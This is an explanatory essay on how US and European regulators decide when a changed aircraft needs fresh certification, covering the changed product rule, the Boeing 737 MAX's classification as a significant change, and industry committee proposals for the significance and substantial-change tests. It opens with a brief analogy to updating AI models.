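# When a changed aircraft counts as new: derivative certification, shared type ratings and the parallel with AI model versions

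## Type certificates, type ratings and the 737 family

A derivative is an aircraft model that a regulator approves as a change to an earlier model. Most new airliners enter service as derivatives. The regulator keeps the earlier approval, examines the manufacturer's changes, and extends the approval to cover them. Pilots of the earlier model can often move to the derivative after a short course, because one entry on their licence covers both. Extending the approval and shortening the training both depend on a judgement about how much the derivative differs from the earlier model. Investigators have documented that judgement in unusual detail for the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes less than five months apart. AI developers and the lawmakers who regulate them face a related problem when a developer updates an existing model and someone has to decide which safety tests to repeat.

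### Approving a design

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it after reviewing engineering data and carrying out inspections and tests. A type certificate alone does not allow an individual aircraft to fly. Bart Elias of the Congressional Research Service explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) that the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that its factories can reproduce the design reliably, and that each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Airliners belong to the "transport category", which covers aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds or with 20 or more seats. Their designs must meet Part 25 of the federal aviation rules.

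A type certificate normally has no expiry date. The FAA can suspend or revoke one but rarely does, so a manufacturer can still build on an approval from the 1960s. When the certificate holder wants to change the design, it applies for an amended type certificate. According to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*, the amendment approves both the modification and how it affects the original design. The approval therefore covers effects on parts that haven't been redesigned, such as the change in wing loads caused by a heavier engine. Anyone else who wants to make a major change, such as a firm that converts passenger jets into freighters, needs a supplemental type certificate, under a rule cited in the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*.

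If the FAA judges that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of compliance, the applicant must seek a new type certificate rather than amend the existing one. The FAA has never judged a change to the 737 to be that extensive.

The certification basis is the list of safety standards, each in a dated version, that a particular design must meet. The dates matter because the FAA keeps amending Part 25, so a rule on one subject may exist in half a dozen versions. A new design has to meet the latest versions, but a derivative can sometimes meet earlier ones. According to an FAA notice about the 737-8, the first MAX model, Boeing had to meet either the rules already listed in the 737's type certificate or those in force when it applied, except where the FAA agreed to earlier amendments (FAA, 2016). The rules in the certificate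 began with Part 25 as it stood on February 1, 1965.

On the 737-8, the fastener standard that applies varies by part. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves foreign designs for use in Europe, lists the aircraft's obligations in its *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (2025). Most of the aircraft must meet the European fastener standard in a version that took effect in July 2011. For certain flight-control parts, including the elevator actuator and the cable runs to the elevator, rudder and stabilizer, EASA accepts one paragraph of the American standard at "Amendment 0", its original text. Two bolts on the same new aircraft can therefore fall under rules written some 46 years apart. The older rule does not make a part unsafe, since the part may have a long and good service record. But a passenger cannot tell from the approval of the whole aircraft which version of a standard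 any one part meets.

Even the newest standards in a certification basis are some years old by the time an aircraft flies. EASA used June 30, 2012 as the reference date for the 737-8's requirements, and the aircraft was approved in March 2017. An applicant may choose to meet later amendments, and Boeing chose to meet some of them.

When no adequate standard exists, the FAA writes a special condition for the aircraft. It did this for the 737-8's behaviour in a roll. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) records that the new model had electronic flight controls that affected manoeuvring, and that the FAA considered the existing requirements inadequate for them. Elias noted that the FAA has relied more on such conditions as cockpit automation has outpaced the rules.

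After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the approval of the MAX's flight controls. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a certification basis that combined rules from 1967, rules current when Boeing applied, and rules from the decades between. The changed product rule, sections 21.19 and 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, governs such mixtures.

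### Approving the pilots

The FAA approves aircraft designs separately from deciding who may fly them. Its Aircraft Certification Service approves designs, while its Flight Standards Service sets the requirements for pilots and airlines. The FAA's organisation chart has listed a separate executive director for each. Both services were long part of the Aviation Safety Organization. In January 2026, the aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reported that the FAA had moved that organization's certification and oversight work to a new Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization.

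For a new or changed aircraft, Flight Standards convenes a Flight Standardization Board. The board decides whether pilots need a type rating, the entry on a pilot's licence that permits flying a given aircraft type, and the minimum training they need. If the aircraft is a variant of an existing type, the board can draw up tables that set out how the variants differ and what a pilot moving between them must learn. This differences training can range from reading to much more demanding instruction. FAA inspectors use the tables when they review an airline's training plan.

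Type certificates and type ratings are easy to confuse, but aircraft that share one do not have to share the other. Boeing's 757 and 767 have separate type certificates, yet the FAA lets pilots fly both on a common type rating.

But the decisions depend on each other. Engineers who assess the danger of a failure assume that pilots will recognise it and respond within a certain time, and whether they do depends partly on training. The board can only require training on features it knows about. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, urged the FAA and Boeing to re-examine assumptions about how pilots respond when flight controls move without a command.

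### Delegation to the manufacturer

The FAA delegates some of the checking to designees, many of them employees of the manufacturers, who carry out tests and inspections and make certain findings on its behalf. Federal aviation agencies have relied on private individuals in this way since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA created the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, under which it delegates to a company as a whole and a unit of the company's own staff does the work. By Elias's count, 13 manufacturers were authorized in 2021 to do type certification work on their own products. Boeing could also perform production and airworthiness certification.

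The FAA argues that delegating routine work lets it focus its limited staff on safety-critical and novel matters. It probably could not manage without some delegation. In 2021 its Aircraft Certification Service had about 1,350 people to oversee roughly 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners had about 40.

One objection to delegation is that designees judge the products of the company that pays them. In law, designees act independently of their employer when they perform a delegated function, and the FAA can withdraw a delegation or reverse a decision at any time. But the FAA found evidence of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit, and when Boeing then surveyed them in 2016, almost 40 per cent of respondents said they had perceived such pressure. The survey recorded perceptions, so it cannot show that any particular finding by a designee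 was wrong, but Boeing had little reason to exaggerate the result. Congress later made interference with these units unlawful in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

### The 737 from 1967 to the MAX

The FAA certified the first 737, the 737-100, on December 15, 1967. Three more generations followed. The second, made up of the 737-300, -400 and -500, replaced the original Pratt & Whitney engines with CFM engines, starting in 1984. The third, the Next Generation, arrived in the 1990s and runs from the 737-600 to the 737-900ER. The fourth is the MAX, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts as the 12th derivative of the 1967 aircraft. Boeing applied in January 2012 to add the 737-8 to the existing type certificate, and the FAA granted the amendment on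 March 8, 2017.

The 737 grew considerably over successive versions, though each step was much smaller than the total change. The 737-100 was 28.65 metres long, and the 737-8 is 39.5 metres. Maximum take-off weight rose about 42 per cent, from 128,100 pounds for the first generation to 182,200 for the 737-8.

The changes from the Next Generation to the MAX began with new engines, the CFM LEAP-1B. They burn less fuel than the old ones but are larger, and the 737's wing sits low, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher and lengthened the nose landing gear to keep them clear of the ground. Boeing altered the structure to carry them, which added weight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also lists new winglets, a reshaped rear body, and spoilers (panels on the upper wing) that respond to electrical signals. Because the new engines affected how the aircraft pitched, Boeing added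 the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, with modified flight-control software and revised pilot training.

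Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification of the MAX followed the regulations. The House Committee replied that if a compliant aeroplane can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". The majority party's staff wrote the committee's report, so one might discount its language. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which had no party affiliation, was more measured. It noted that airliners worldwide had averaged only one fatal crash for every two and a half to three million flights over five years, under a certification process much like the one it was criticising. But it also found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule on the MAX's flight controls, and its chairman warned that compliance with every applicable standard does not necessarily ensure safety. The two inquiries agree on this narrower point, which is the most important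 one for derivatives.

The FAA approved the smallest 737 MAX in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade*). On October 20 it approved the largest, the 230-seat MAX 10, again through an amended type certificate. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, and it has an improved system for measuring the angle at which air meets the wing. A derivative can sometimes force improvements on the models it came from. The MAX 10's approval triggered a requirement for airlines to fit existing MAX aircraft with related protections by October 2029.

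### Why derivatives are attractive

A manufacturer that keeps most of an existing design pays to develop, test and build tooling only for the parts it changes. It can also expect to deliver sooner, since the changed product rule does not require a new assessment of unaffected areas. Parts that have been in service for years have a known record of wear and failure, which testing cannot fully reproduce for a new part. An airline whose pilots hold one type rating for the whole fleet can assign any crew to any aircraft without taking pilots off the roster for long courses.

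These savings are not guaranteed. The MAX 10 won approval nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (2026). Customers evidently still want the aircraft. Boeing reported 1,555 orders for it, more than 30 per cent of its undelivered MAX orders, and Boeing (2026) presented the family's "common architecture" as a selling point.

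Most of the benefit disappears, however, if the regulator treats the changed aircraft as new or if its pilots need long retraining. A great deal of money therefore depends on how much of the aircraft the regulator must examine again and how much its pilots must relearn.

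## How the changed product rule classifies a change

The changed product rule defines classes of change, which the FAA uses to decide how much of a changed aircraft to examine again. Most changes only have to meet the standards the aircraft already meets. A significant change must in principle meet the latest standards, and a substantial change requires a new type certificate. The FAA wrote the rule because earlier rules let a manufacturer modify an aircraft for decades without having to meet many of the newer standards.

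### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Before the early 1940s, a US manufacturer that changed an approved aircraft, even by offering a different engine, had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), this was not a great burden, because standards changed slowly and were usually about the same as those the original aircraft had met. Once technology began to advance quickly, the standards changed with it, and a manufacturer applying for a new certificate could face very different requirements. To relieve manufacturers of this burden, the FAA's predecessor agency began to require a new certificate only for quite extensive changes.

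For a less extensive change, the old version of section 21.101 let the manufacturer meet either the standards already listed in the type certificate or those in force on the date it applied. The FAA could not require the newer standards simply because they would make the aircraft safer. If the change involved a novel feature that the listed standards did not adequately cover, the FAA could intervene, but only to require the level of safety those standards had established.

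By the 1990s manufacturers were developing fewer completely new designs and modifying old ones more often. Some aircraft in production had evolved from models that the FAA had approved 25 years earlier. Small changes from one version to the next could add up to a considerable difference from the original. Manufacturers did not have to show that these aircraft met all current standards. The FAA did not think the aircraft were unsafe, because in practice they had features that addressed the intent of most of those standards.

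The FAA proposed the rule in May 1997, after advisory work in 1994, and published the final version on June 7, 2000. The new section 21.101 reversed the default, so an applicant now has to meet the latest standards for the change and the areas it affects unless the rule specifically allows older ones. The FAA applied the same procedure to supplemental type certificates so that nobody could avoid newer standards by applying for a different kind of approval. As published, the rule was to apply to airliner projects from December 10, 2001.

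The FAA chose not to require every part of every changed aircraft to meet the latest standards. It argued that redesigning parts that a change does not affect would be expensive and might make the aircraft less safe, because new designs bring unforeseen problems. It also saw little sense in altering a well-understood design with an acceptable service record to satisfy a new standard, unless the standard addressed a deficiency in that design or the service record had no bearing on the standard. This argument seems right for a part that does the same job under the same conditions as before, but it is weaker for a part that looks the same and now does something else. Much of the later dispute about the rule concerns such parts.

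### The procedure

The FAA explains how to apply the rule in an advisory circular, a guidance document that manufacturers may follow but do not have to. Its 2016 edition, the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), sets out eight steps. The applicant proposes the classification and the standards, and the FAA makes the final decision on both. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on the aircraft, automatically count as not significant. For other changes the procedure runs as follows:

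1. The applicant identifies the baseline product, meaning the existing model that it proposes to change, and describes the changes in broad terms such as "thrust increase". It must also count earlier changes of the same kind if they did not bring newer standards with them.
2. The applicant checks that the change is not substantial. If it is, the applicant must seek a new type certificate and the procedure stops here.
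3. The applicant may volunteer to meet all the latest standards, in which case nobody needs to classify the change any further.
4. Otherwise, the applicant sorts the changes into groups that depend on one another and changes that stand alone.
5. The applicant and the FAA judge whether each group, and each stand-alone change, is significant.
6. The applicant lists every area that the change affects, together with the standards that apply there. An affected area may be one that nobody has redesigned.
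7. If the change is significant and the applicant wants to use older standards in an affected area, it must justify an exception.
8. The FAA checks whether the resulting certification basis is adequate. If it is not, the FAA adds later standards or writes special conditions.

The FAA deals with the accumulation of small changes mainly by requiring that earlier changes be counted. If a manufacturer proposes a 5 per cent increase in weight after increases of 4 per cent and 3 per cent under the old standards, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent. The count restarts whenever the manufacturer brings the standards for the affected area up to date. If the most recent of the earlier increases had come with newer standards, only the new 5 per cent would count. An aircraft can therefore grow a great deal over its history without any single step counting as large, provided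 that the manufacturer updates the standards along the way. This is not a fault if the test is meant to keep standards current, but it may be if the test has another purpose.

Grouping prevents an applicant from presenting one large change as several small ones. The FAA regards changes as related if one cannot exist without another, or is a precondition for it. To carry more passengers, for example, a manufacturer may insert an extra section of fuselage, which adds weight and so requires more thrust. The FAA judges the longer fuselage, the weight and the thrust together. If the manufacturer also modernises the cockpit, the FAA would normally judge that separately, because carrying more passengers does not require new cockpit displays. The FAA groups a new cabin interior with the longer fuselage, because cabin length affects how people survive a crash and get out.

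A manufacturer that volunteers to meet the latest standards at step 3 avoids an argument over how the change is classified, but those standards become the starting point for future related changes in the same area. A manufacturer planning a long series of derivatives therefore has some reason not to volunteer.

| Class of change | Test | Standards that apply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | In practice, the change meets none of the three criteria for significance | Those in the existing certification basis, unless they are inadequate for the change | Adding emergency floats to a helicopter |
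| Significant | The change meets at least one of the criteria | The latest, for the change and the areas it affects, apart from exceptions | Pressurising a fuselage that was unpressurised |
| Substantial | The change is so extensive that the manufacturer must show nearly all compliance again | The latest, for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate | Replacing a high wing with a low one |

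### The criteria for significance

Under section 21.101, a change is automatically significant if "the general configuration or the principles of construction are not retained", or if the "assumptions used for certification of the product to be changed do not remain valid".

A change to the general configuration distinguishes the aircraft from other models, for example in its performance or in whether major components are interchangeable. A change in materials or building methods counts as a change to the principles of construction if it affects the strength or operating characteristics of the whole aircraft and would require extensive reinvestigation. Switching an entire wing from metal to composite material would probably qualify, but switching a single bracket would not.

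The assumptions used for certification are harder to define. The FAA gives the example of a land aircraft converted to operate from water. The engineers who approved the original had no reason to consider how it would behave on water, so their work does not cover the new use. The same applies to pressurising an unpressurised fuselage or flying an aircraft outside the range of speeds and altitudes it was designed for.

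All of these tests apply at "product level", meaning that the FAA looks at a change's effect on the whole aircraft, so a change to a single system can be significant. The FAA's examples of changes that might qualify include winglets, leading-edge slats, and converting primary flight controls to fly-by-wire (controls that respond to electrical signals). The model name doesn't determine the classification, because a manufacturer may rename an aircraft that has no significant changes or keep the old name for one that does.

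Changes that are not significant may need a good deal of testing, but they leave the aircraft much as it was. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) reviews each of the FAA's helicopter examples. Those that the FAA classes as not significant include a searchlight, a windscreen, skis for landing on snow, and a change from one hydraulic fluid to a similar one. For weight and thrust, the traditional dividing line is an increase of about 10 per cent.

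The examples do not always help. The committee found that the FAA had listed one of them, an upgrade of helicopter equipment for flying on instruments, in both the significant and the not-significant tables, with a different explanatory note in each, so an applicant could have cited the guidance for either classification. The error is probably easy to fix, but the FAA tells applicants to classify unlisted changes by comparing them with listed ones, so contradictions in the list can lead to inconsistent classifications of other changes.

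### How the FAA classified the 737-8

Boeing applied for approval of the 737-8 in January 2012, when the 2010 edition of the guidance was in use. The criteria in the rule itself were the same. The list of changes had 201 items: 94 to systems, 56 to the airframe, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload. Boeing developed the MAX because of its new engines, yet propulsion made up less than a fifth of the list. The numbers are only a rough guide to where the important changes were, since a new engine and a small change to a cabin fitting might each count as one item. But they indicate how far the effects of new engines can spread through an aircraft.

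The procedure would put most of the 737 MAX's best-known changes in a single group, because Boeing made them to accommodate the new engines. The resulting aircraft differed from the Next Generation 737 in external shape, weight, performance and handling.

In July 2012 the FAA found that the 737-8 was a significant product-level change, so the latest standards applied by default to everything Boeing changed and everything those changes affected. Many people think the FAA approved the MAX with little scrutiny as a minor update to an old aircraft, which is understandable because the FAA later described the changes as minor on a web page. But in the FAA's terminology a minor change has no appreciable effect, and the agency did not classify the 737-8 that way when it made its finding.

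Parts of the MAX kept old standards because the rule doesn't require updates to areas that a change leaves unaffected, and it allows exceptions even when the change is significant. A stricter test for significance might affect other aircraft, but it would have made no difference to the MAX, because the FAA had already classified it as a significant change in 2012.

Because the FAA judged the change significant, Boeing had to justify each older standard it wanted to use in an affected area. If the FAA had judged the change not significant, Boeing could have kept the existing certification basis throughout, except where the FAA found it inadequate. The finding therefore shifted the burden of proof to Boeing, although the effect of this shift depends on how readily the FAA accepts the justifications.

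The FAA also made the finding early, about six months after Boeing applied and nearly five years before it approved the aircraft. When an applicant first identifies its changes, the FAA asks only for broad descriptions and does not require complex technical details. This is sensible, because a manufacturer needs to know early which standards it must design to. But a classification based on broad descriptions cannot determine how closely engineers will later examine any one function, such as MCAS. Under the current guidance, the FAA may have to re-evaluate the certification basis if the design evolves during the certification programme.

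### The industry committee and its definitions

In 2021 the FAA set up a working group with foreign authorities to review the changed product rule. The group's members were the authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan, according to CAEP (2024), the environmental committee of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The group published its recommendations in 2022. In April 2024 the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to consider those recommendations and the relevant requirements of the 2020 certification act.

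All 23 of the committee's voting members came from manufacturers, other aviation companies and trade associations, and Boeing and Airbus each had a seat. Officials from the FAA and foreign authorities gave technical support as observers. In the charter, the FAA called for a membership balanced in viewpoints and interests, but no voting member represented pilots, airlines or passengers, and the meetings were closed to the public. The members probably understood the rule better than almost anyone else, but they worked for or represented the companies that pay when the FAA finds a change significant, so it is worth checking whether their proposals favor those companies.

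In its first report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) reasonably objected that the existing definitions consist mainly of examples, so different applicants and authorities interpret them differently. It proposed new wording for all three criteria and a revised set of examples to match, but left the examples for large airliners until later.

Two of the committee's 2024 proposals were particularly important. The first would limit the term "product level change" to changes that affect an aircraft's "key operational and design characteristics" and make the aircraft distinct from the baseline. Under the second, the assumptions used for certification would stop being valid if a change introduced new or different types of hazard at product level, or if it altered the aircraft so much that the manufacturer could no longer reuse or extrapolate its original approach to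 showing compliance. An increase in passenger numbers, for example, would not invalidate the assumptions if the manufacturer could extrapolate from its existing evacuation tests.

The foreign authorities objected to the committee's definition of a product-level change. In August 2025 the working group told the committee that the definition was complex and imprecise, and would probably add subjectivity and change the number of significant findings, possibly lowering it. They said "operational and design characteristics" could be read as requiring a change to both kinds of characteristic, when a change to either should be enough. They also disagreed with letting a manufacturer avoid a significant finding because it could reuse or extrapolate existing data, and worried that the definition of assumptions was too restrictive.

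The authorities did not estimate how many findings would change, and the committee did not test its wording on enough past airliner projects to say. The concern is still plausible, because an extrapolation can look sound to the people making it even when the new aircraft behaves in ways they did not expect. If the ability to extrapolate also determines whether the latest standards apply, a manufacturer that is confident in its old data faces less of the scrutiny that might show its confidence is misplaced.

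The committee conceded some of this in its 2026 addendum. It said it had never meant to require both kinds of characteristic, and it merged them into a single list of "product key characteristics". These include the size and shape of the fuselage, the type and location of the engines, the maximum take-off weight, the handling qualities and the crew requirements. A change that affects any of these is now a product-level change. It is significant if, together with all relevant earlier changes to the baseline, it also alters the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions used for certification.

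The committee also removed the word "extrapolated" from its definition of assumptions, but the new definition is narrower in another respect. In 2024 the committee proposed two separate ways in which assumptions could fail, one of which was a new type of hazard. In 2026 it combined them, so the assumptions now fail only when a change introduces or modifies hazards so much that the manufacturer cannot reuse its original compliance approach, for example because it needs new test methods. A new hazard that engineers could investigate with familiar methods would apparently not be enough.

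The committee argues that the existing criterion is too vague, and that some people see it as a "wild card" for making any change significant. That may be so, and a manufacturer needs to be able to predict the outcome. But familiar methods can give the wrong answer if engineers have misjudged the hazard they apply them to. It also isn't obvious why the need for a new kind of test should decide whether an aircraft has to meet newer standards.

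The committee's replacement list also omits pilot training from the definition, though it mentions the minimum crew and how pilots interact with the aircraft's systems. The FAA's current guidance gives pilot training, where necessary, as an example of the characteristics that the original assumptions cover. The FAA might still treat training as part of the crew requirements. If it did not, a manufacturer could make a change that required pilots to learn something new without calling the old assumptions into question.

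Under the new definitions, an aircraft like the 737-8 would probably still count as a significant change. Elsewhere in the addendum, the committee considers a hypothetical airliner with a new type of engine that is heavier, has a larger fan, and affects flight characteristics, loads and the attachment to the wing. It classifies that aircraft as a significant change. The new definitions would matter more for borderline changes, such as a new set of cockpit systems or a moderate increase in weight.

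### Whether newer standards should affect the classification

The committee and the foreign authorities disagree most sharply about standards that the FAA adopts after approving the baseline aircraft. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace an aircraft's cockpit systems and change how they interact with the pilots. The change might not be significant by itself, but suppose the FAA has tightened its standard for alerting the crew to failures since it approved the original cockpit. The foreign authorities argue that the tighter standard may show that the original assumptions no longer hold, and that the FAA should be able to consider this when deciding whether the change is significant. They make a similar argument about a new wing and later fuel tank safety standards.

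The FAA's documents conflict on whether later amendments to the regulations can affect whether a change is significant. Under section 21.101, the FAA must consider a change in the context of earlier design changes and "all related revisions to the applicable regulations". When it issued the rule in 2000, the FAA said it would consider the latest amendments in judging significance. But its 2016 guidance states that the importance of a later amendment cannot make a change significant.

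The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants regulators to disregard later standards when deciding whether a change is significant. Its best argument is that if one tightened standard made a change significant, the manufacturer would have to meet the latest version of every standard that applied to the affected area, or justify an exception for each. The manufacturer might abandon the change because of the expense, even if the change would have made an older aircraft safer. The committee also argues that regulators have no consistent way to rank the importance of amendments. When the FAA proposes a new standard, it does not assess whether the standard should affect the classification of later changes. A foreign authority reviewing an American approval might therefore call a change significant after the FAA had decided that it was not.

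The committee adds that it knows of no change that became significant only because of a later standard. This is not a strong reason to remove the power, because if regulators have never used it, removing it would save manufacturers little. The foreign authorities presumably want to keep it for a case that the other criteria would miss.

In exchange, the committee would add to the rule that an applicant cannot use an older standard if it is inadequate. The FAA already checks for this at the last step of its procedure, but section 21.101 has not mentioned adequacy since 2000. At the time, the FAA thought the provision unnecessary because the new rule would require later standards anyway. Some people have since understood the rule to mean that every standard reverts to the old version once the FAA finds a change not significant. The committee's amendment would correct that.

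In the cockpit example, the FAA could require the newer alerting standard under either approach, but the approaches differ in who has to make the case. If the change is significant, the manufacturer must justify keeping the old standard. Otherwise, the FAA must find that the old standard is inadequate, with fewer staff and usually less knowledge of the aircraft than the manufacturer has. The foreign authorities' approach is harder to predict, but it gives the work to the manufacturer, which is better able to do it.

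No member voted against the 2026 addendum. Sixteen concurred as written, six (including Boeing) concurred with comments or exceptions, and one did not vote. This is evidence of industry agreement, but the authorities that raised the objections had no vote.

### Progress towards a new rule

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, Congress gave the FAA 18 months to propose a revision of section 21.101. Among other changes, the proposal would require public notice before the FAA grants certain exceptions. The FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

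It appears to have missed both dates. The FAA extended the committee's charter on March 31, 2026, more than four months after the statutory deadline, and the committee's job was still to evaluate the need for new rulemaking. The committee submitted its addendum on July 8, a week before the charter was due to expire. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposals on changed products dated between early July and mid-September 2026. In June 2026, the FAA did propose modernising its certification standards for airliners and their engines, partly to reduce the number of special conditions and exemptions. That proposal would also affect derivatives, because it would change the latest standards that a significant change has to meet.

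The European counterpart, point 21.A.101 of the EU's certification regulation, uses the same criteria for significance but also covers operational suitability data, which EASA approves along with the design and which includes the minimum training for pilots. EASA proposed its own revision of the rule and its guidance in 2024. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee noted this proposal when it supported adding the term "product level" to the regulations. If the FAA and EASA adopt different definitions, the same derivative could be significant under one agency's rule and not under the other's.

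## Whether a change is compared with the previous version or the original design

A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if its change to an aircraft is substantial, and whether it counts as substantial depends heavily on which earlier aircraft the regulator uses for comparison. An aircraft may differ only moderately from the previous model but greatly from the one the FAA first approved. Regulators and manufacturers have generally compared each new version with the previous one, so a design can grow for decades without ever counting as new.

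### The test for a new type certificate

Under section 21.19 of the federal aviation regulations, a change is substantial if it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The FAA explains in its 2016 guidance that this happens when most of the evidence behind the earlier approval no longer applies. Engineers often show that a changed part complies by arguing that it resembles one the FAA has already accepted. If the new aircraft differs so much that the old models and methods cannot support such arguments, the change is substantial.

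The FAA's examples for airliners are extreme, such as moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, changing the number or location of the engines, replacing an all-metal aeroplane with an all-composite one, and going from subsonic to supersonic flight. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee reviewed past projects in 2024 and found that manufacturers typically treat a change to the main physical configuration as a new product and apply for a new certificate without analysing whether the rule requires one. The test therefore rarely forces a manufacturer to apply for a new certificate when it had not already decided to.

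The guidance offers little help with less obvious cases. The committee found that this had led to inconsistent decisions and that people had sometimes failed to consider section 21.19 at all.

### How moderate changes add up

Suppose the FAA treated any weight increase above 45 per cent as substantial, and a manufacturer raised the maximum weight of a 100,000-pound aircraft by 20 per cent three times, to 120,000, then 144,000, then 172,800 pounds. If the FAA compared each version with the one before it, none of the increases would count as substantial. If it compared them with the original, the second version would be just under the threshold, at 44 per cent heavier, and the third would be well over it, at 73 per cent. Comparing each version only with its predecessor sets no limit on total growth, so after ten such increases the aircraft could weigh more than six times as much as the original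 without any change having counted as substantial.

The significance test deals with only part of this problem, because its count of earlier changes restarts whenever the manufacturer updates the standards for the affected area. A manufacturer can meet the latest standards for wing loads without anyone checking whether a wing, a cockpit and flight controls from three different decades still work well together.

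Section 21.19 does not specify a point of comparison. According to the committee, people have historically applied it much like the significance test, comparing the change with the existing model that the manufacturer proposes to modify. The international authorities that reviewed the changed product rule after the 737 MAX crashes said this was never the intention. In their view, the change should be compared with the original aircraft, or with a later one whose compliance the regulator had fully investigated.

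### The authorities' proposal for a fixed reference

In the 2020 certification act, Congress told the FAA to consider two blunter solutions. One was a time limit, after which nobody could amend a type certificate. The other was to rule out amended certificates for aircraft with certain features, such as a new or revised flight control system. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), which summarises the authorities' conclusions, the agency asked the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, to study the time limit. MITRE advised against it after assessing the costs and benefits. It suggested that regulators instead identify the standards most critical to safety and decide how far manufacturers should be able to negotiate each one.

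The authorities reached much the same view of the time limit. This seems right, since age is a poor measure of change. A time limit would penalise a manufacturer that had barely altered a sound design, but would not restrict one that transformed its aircraft within a few years.

The authorities instead proposed a fixed point of comparison, the reference type design, which they defined as the configuration the regulator approved at the initial certification. A later configuration could replace it only if the manufacturer showed that the whole aircraft met every requirement in force at the time of the application, with no exceptions for older standards. This would take much of the work involved in getting a new certificate. In the weight example, the third increase would count as 73 per cent unless the manufacturer had already brought the whole aircraft up to date.

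The 2022 recommendations also call for objective criteria based on historical data and adjusted for different kinds of product. To keep decisions consistent, they call for an advisory board at each authority. Most of the authorities wanted to keep the wording about a "substantially complete investigation" and explain it better in guidance.

The authorities were cautious about numerical limits. In a passage the committee quotes, they accept that limits on weight and thrust would be predictable but say such limits could be unfair, because only some designers leave room for growth in the original design. Two manufacturers might reach the same percentage change after very different amounts of redesign. The authorities therefore wanted the extent of the redesign to be the main test, with the numbers only as an indication.

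### Three characteristics out of five

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee did not want a reference type design that differed from the existing model, but it drafted its recommendations assuming the FAA would adopt one. It rejected every test based on a single criterion, except for the rare aircraft that moves into another regulatory category. At the authorities' suggestion, it proposed counting how many key characteristics had changed. A change to a transport aircraft would be substantial if it affected at least three of the following five characteristics.

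| Characteristic | What would count for a transport aircraft |
|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | For example, a high wing in place of a low one, a second deck, engines on the wing instead of the tail, or a fully composite airframe in place of a metal one |
| Airframe and structure | Any one of these: fuselage circumference changes by more than 20%; fuselage length by more than 40%; exposed wing area, horizontal tail area or vertical tail area by more than 30%; wing sweep by more than 5 degrees; or a change of similar scale to the main structure |
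| Aircraft systems | Accumulated changes to critical systems that extensively affect the overall architecture, or critical aspects of how the crew interacts with the aircraft |
| Propulsion | Engines that work on different principles |
| Thrust or weight | Thrust, maximum take-off weight or both change by more than 45% |

Small aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats would have nearly the same thresholds. Helicopters would have lower ones, such as 20 per cent for fuselage length and 35 per cent for power or weight, because they are more sensitive to weight.

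The committee's main evidence against a single threshold is that aircraft have grown by very different amounts without counting as substantial changes. Weight and thrust on Airbus's single-aisle family rose by about 30 per cent, and Airbus changed little else except the fuselage, which it lengthened. On the Cessna 560XL, a business jet, weight and thrust rose by up to 87 per cent over the original certificate, and the fuselage length and wingspan grew by about 20 per cent. According to the committee, neither aircraft needed anything like a complete investigation. It argues that a low limit would be unfair to some manufacturers, while a high one, such as 200 per cent, would let others keep amending a certificate for an aircraft that needed full examination.

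This is good evidence that weight and thrust are poor measures of how much compliance work a change requires. It is weaker evidence that regulators classified the Cessna correctly, because the committee relies on past classifications and the authorities doubt the comparison behind them. One of the committee's unnamed examples has almost the same figures as the Cessna, with weight up 89 per cent, thrust up 92 per cent, and length and wingspan up by about a fifth. The committee notes that this aircraft would count as substantial under the committee's own test. The figures suggest that it belongs to the same Cessna family. If it does, the committee is using that family to show the weakness of a single threshold even though, by the committee's test, the family has changed too much to stay on its certificate.

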